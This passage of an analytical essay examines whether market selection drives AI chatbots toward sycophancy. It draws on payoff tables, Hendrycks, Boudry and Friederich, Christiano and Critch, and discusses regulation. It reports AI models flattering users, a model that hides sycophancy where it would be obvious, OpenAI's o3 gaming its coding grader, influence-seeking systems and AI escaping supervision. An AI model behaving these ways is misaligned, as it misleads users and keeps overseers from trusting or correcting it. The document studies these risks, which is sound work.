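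The evidence that companies can reduce sycophancy when they try is mixed. OpenAI made GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but xAI tried to do the same with Grok 4.1 and failed. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who expected targeted fixes to bring only small improvements. OpenAI's later reduction was larger than Koyejo expected, at least on OpenAI's own test. Companies seem able to change a model's sycophancy a lot, but not always in the direction they want.

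The third step depends on what counts as alignment. A flattering model is misaligned by the standard of users' welfare, even if its developer could quickly change it. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 also failed by the standard of the developer's intentions, because OpenAI's published policy prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the model "so clearly has different goals" from those OpenAI wanted. His claim goes beyond the evidence, because the model's behaviour broke the policy but did not reveal its goals.

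### What each company controls

The usual reply to the second step is that no company controls which settings survive in the market, even if each company controls its own model. Similarly, a baker can set the price of her bread but cannot decide how many customers will pay it.

An invented example shows what this reply requires. Two companies each earn 10 when their chatbots are equally agreeable. Flattery costs a company 1 in complaints and bad publicity. If only one company flatters, it may also take business from its candid rival. The table gives company A's earnings first and company B's second.

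| Company A | Company B | Candid company loses 3 to its rival | Candid company loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Flattering | Candid | 12, 7 | 9, 10 |
| Candid | Flattering | 7, 12 | 10, 9 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |

When candid models lose users, company A earns more by flattering users, whether company B is candid (12 instead of 10) or flattering (9 instead of 7). Company B faces the same choice, so both flatter and earn 9, although they would prefer to both be candid and earn 10. Each company fully controls its own model throughout.

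If companies lose no users by being candid, each earns 10 by being candid and 9 by flattering, whatever its rival does. The reply then fails, and a company that flatters anyway is solely responsible for doing so. Flattery costs 1 in this example, so it is profitable only if it takes more than 1 from the candid company. Where users can recognise accurate advice and switch to it, candour may even win business.

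The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many users a company would lose if its model were somewhat franker than its rivals' models. A company could measure this, but neither Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment nor OpenAI's published account of its April 2025 test provides the number.

Even a real loss of users may not force a company to flatter. Suppose the candid company in the table earns 7 and needs 8 to cover its costs. It must change course or close, so market pressure determines the setting. If it needs only 5, it can stay candid and profitable with fewer users. It would then flatter only because it preferred earning 9 to earning 7, which is the kind of business decision Schneier describes.

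### Target, motive and governance

"Concern about alignment" can mean at least three things here. Institutions may set the wrong target, so that companies train and choose models for user approval rather than benefit to users. A model may have the wrong motive and seek approval for its own reasons. Or governance may be too weak to make companies correct a fault they know about.

These problems can occur separately. A company that pursues approval might end up with a model that praises people out of habit. A model might learn to seek high scores from an automatic grader in a coding exercise that no customer sees. And legislators might neglect a danger unrelated to either.

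The selection argument most strongly supports the concern that companies are optimising for the wrong target. If its premises hold, the market rewards approval-seeking even when companies have sincere policies against it. The commercial explanation is compatible with this, since it also attributes models' agreeableness to business incentives. The two sides can disagree about who is to blame and still agree that companies are optimising for something other than users' welfare.

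Selection for approval gives much less support to the concern about motive, because a fixed style, a biased wish to help and an approval-seeking motive can all produce the same flattery. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that a system that wants influence would do well in training, since good performance is a way to gain influence. He is frightened by how many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But he is partly reassured because training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

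This reasoning applies to almost any training target, including accuracy, so the concern about influence-seeking would remain even if companies stopped selecting for flattery. But flattery adds a difficulty, because people may give more authority to systems that seem pleasant and straightforward. Christiano warns that this makes appearing pleasant and straightforward the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

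The selection argument explains why a company's good intentions are a weak safeguard, but it does not show that governments have failed to provide a better one. Separate evidence for that includes Schneier's point that social media remains largely unregulated in the United States while members of Congress accept large contributions from the technology industry.

### Natural selection or domestication

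Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has made the best-known argument that selection poses a larger danger. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects competition between companies and between armed forces to decide which AI systems spread. He expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

He lists traits that could help a system spread, including being useful, merely appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Sycophancy is an example of merely appearing useful, since people who hold a false belief may reward a model for repeating it. In another of his examples, some companies tell their AI "don't break the law" and others tell it "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law would be advantageous and nobody would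 notice.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's three conditions apply to dog breeding as much as to life in the wild. But the evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes mostly from the wild, where nobody decides which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. AI companies likewise choose which models to develop and release.

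Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human supervision, copied themselves and competed for resources over many generations, selection could make them dangerous.

The comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that market competition must produce power-hungry AI. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about flattery, because domestication favours whatever pleases the people doing the selecting. Boudry himself says that crops and dog breeds arose from "countless individual (and often unconscious) decisions". He thereby concedes the main point of the selection argument, that a trait can spread through people's choices without anyone planning it.

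He adds that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one type will take over. This is plausible for traits users disagree about, such as humour or length. But if most users like being agreed with, their separate choices will all favour agreeable models. The survey of 54 models, all of which favoured the user's side, is consistent with this but does not establish it.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels object to the comparison with breeding for a different reason. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders selected traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers will select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming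 harder to control.

Agreeableness raises a related problem, however intelligent the model is. A chatbot's agreement can make a user overrate its advice, whereas the taste of milk doesn't affect a farmer's judgement of the cow. Selecting for agreeableness therefore weakens people's ability to choose well, even while they keep the power to choose. In April 2025 OpenAI still had the power to withdraw an overly agreeable model update, but it did so only after users had complained.

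### Corrections that follow complaints

Companies correct their models, and Boudry counts this in favour of domestication. When a model behaves deceptively, he says, its developer retrains it and selects against that behaviour in later releases. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

Commercial pressure works best at correcting faults that people notice. Adler told Goldman that a company trying to train out sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Goedecke thinks the April 2025 backlash was against flattery that was too clumsy to work. A company that responded only to that backlash could make the flattery less clumsy without removing it.

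Suppose 1,000 replies contain 60 blatant compliments and 40 subtly one-sided answers. Users complain about half of the compliments but only one in 40 of the one-sided answers, for a total of 31 complaints. The company then reduces the compliments to five but doesn't change the one-sided answers. Complaints fall to about 3.5, a drop of almost 90%, while the number of sycophantic replies falls by only 55%, from 100 to 45.

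But a company does not have to wait for complaints. It can ask a model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions. If the model's answer changes to match, the opinion has influenced it, even if no user would have noticed. Such tests are harder to design for long personal conversations, and training against them has the drawback that Adler describes. Even so, this concern is much weaker for a company that measures sycophancy than for one that only reacts to embarrassment.

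GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own test but no better on some measures of personal advice, which is some evidence that the correction was uneven. These results do not show that training hid the flattery, since it may have left one kind unchanged.

### Work that is hard to check

Approval could matter more in future if people ask AI systems to do work whose quality people cannot judge. Christiano gives the example of someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice, and who can try many messages and keep those that work. This method would not work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Christiano draws the same contrast between making people feel less uncertain and giving them more knowledge, and between raising the satisfaction they report and helping them live well.

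He expects people to manage for a while by noticing where a measure fails and replacing it. Later, the systems may become too complex for people to correct directly, and corrections will depend on trial and error against something easy to measure. He worries about a whole economy run this way, in which human judgement gradually loses its influence. A chatbot that reassures its users is a small example of the same gap between what people can measure and what they want.

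Christiano allows that, in the short term, such a change might look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. People could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. On this view, the commercial explanation should not lower concern, because AI would worsen an existing commercial failure.

Training on tasks with checkable answers works against this trend. Developers can score mathematics against a known answer and run a program to see whether it works. Suppose a rater gives a flattering wrong answer 8 out of 10 and a candid right answer 6, while an automatic check gives 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the check has weight w in the final score and the rater has the rest, the candid answer gets

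10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w

and the flattering answer gets

8(1 − w) = 8 − 8w.

The candid answer wins when w is more than one-sixth, so even a fairly small contribution from a reliable check can outweigh a rater's liking for agreement. If no check exists, w is zero and the flattering answer wins.

Much then depends on whether habits learned on checkable tasks carry over to other subjects. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, training on the simulated outcomes of shopping advice reduced sycophancy elsewhere only slightly. Automatic checks also have errors that models can exploit. One version of OpenAI's o3 learned to follow its coding grader even when this conflicted with its estimate of what the company's leadership wanted. Training on checkable tasks may therefore reduce flattery while preserving, or even strengthening, a tendency to optimise for the score.

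Approval may or may not become more important overall, depending on whether AI takes on work that people cannot judge faster than developers find ways to check it. AI already gives personal advice, which people cannot judge and developers cannot yet check.

### A pressure with no author

A further reason for concern is that the result can arise without anyone wanting it, so no one can end it alone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which the use of AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine is the cause. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts, and gives wars and economies as examples.

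The payoff table is a small example of such a process. If a new company replaced company B and faced the same choices and earnings, it would flatter too. Replacing a chief executive would change nothing unless the new one would accept lower earnings.

One reply to Critch was that a firm whose AI truly served its shareholders could compete as efficiently as any other, so competition alone does not explain why firms would act against their owners' interests. Competition alone does not explain sycophantic chatbots either, so this concern again depends on users rewarding too much agreement. Sycophancy is also a far milder problem than the ones in Critch's stories, and companies have already reversed some of it.

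No company can end the pressure alone, but a rule that binds all of them could. In the first case in the table, a company that gives up flattery by itself earns 7 instead of 9, but if both companies give it up, each earns 10. Fining each flattering company more than 2 would make candour the better choice whatever the other company did. The companies might therefore welcome a rule that bound them both, even if neither would act first.

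The companies might also stay candid without a rule. Suppose each stays candid as long as the other does, and flatters permanently once the other has flattered. A company that flatters first earns 12 instead of 10 in that round, but 9 instead of 10 in every later round, so after three more rounds it is worse off. This works only if its rival notices quickly. If the flattery goes undetected for five rounds, the company gains 10 before it loses anything. Published results on a common sycophancy test would make such an understanding easier to keep.

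Other industries have become safer despite strong competition. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and compete on their safety records. Security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy. In their account, competition need not erode safety when customers want it, regulators set strict standards and the law makes companies pay for harm.

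Those conditions would be harder to meet for sycophancy. A plane crash is public and investigators can usually find its cause, while bad personal advice often goes undiscovered. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for regulators to list them all in advance. A standard for sycophancy would probably have to rely on tests before and after release instead of reports of harm. Regulators would need to keep changing the tests so that companies did not just train models to pass them.

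However, reducing flattery may require only modest coordination. Hendrycks thinks that stopping selection for selfish AI could take unprecedented global cooperation, and Christiano fears that countries which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. A country that required franker chatbots would run little risk of falling behind in either way. Its rule would also apply to every company that sold there, so rules in a few large markets could change what most companies find profitable. If those governments had a workable test for flattery and chose not to use it, they would be partly responsible for the flattery that remained.
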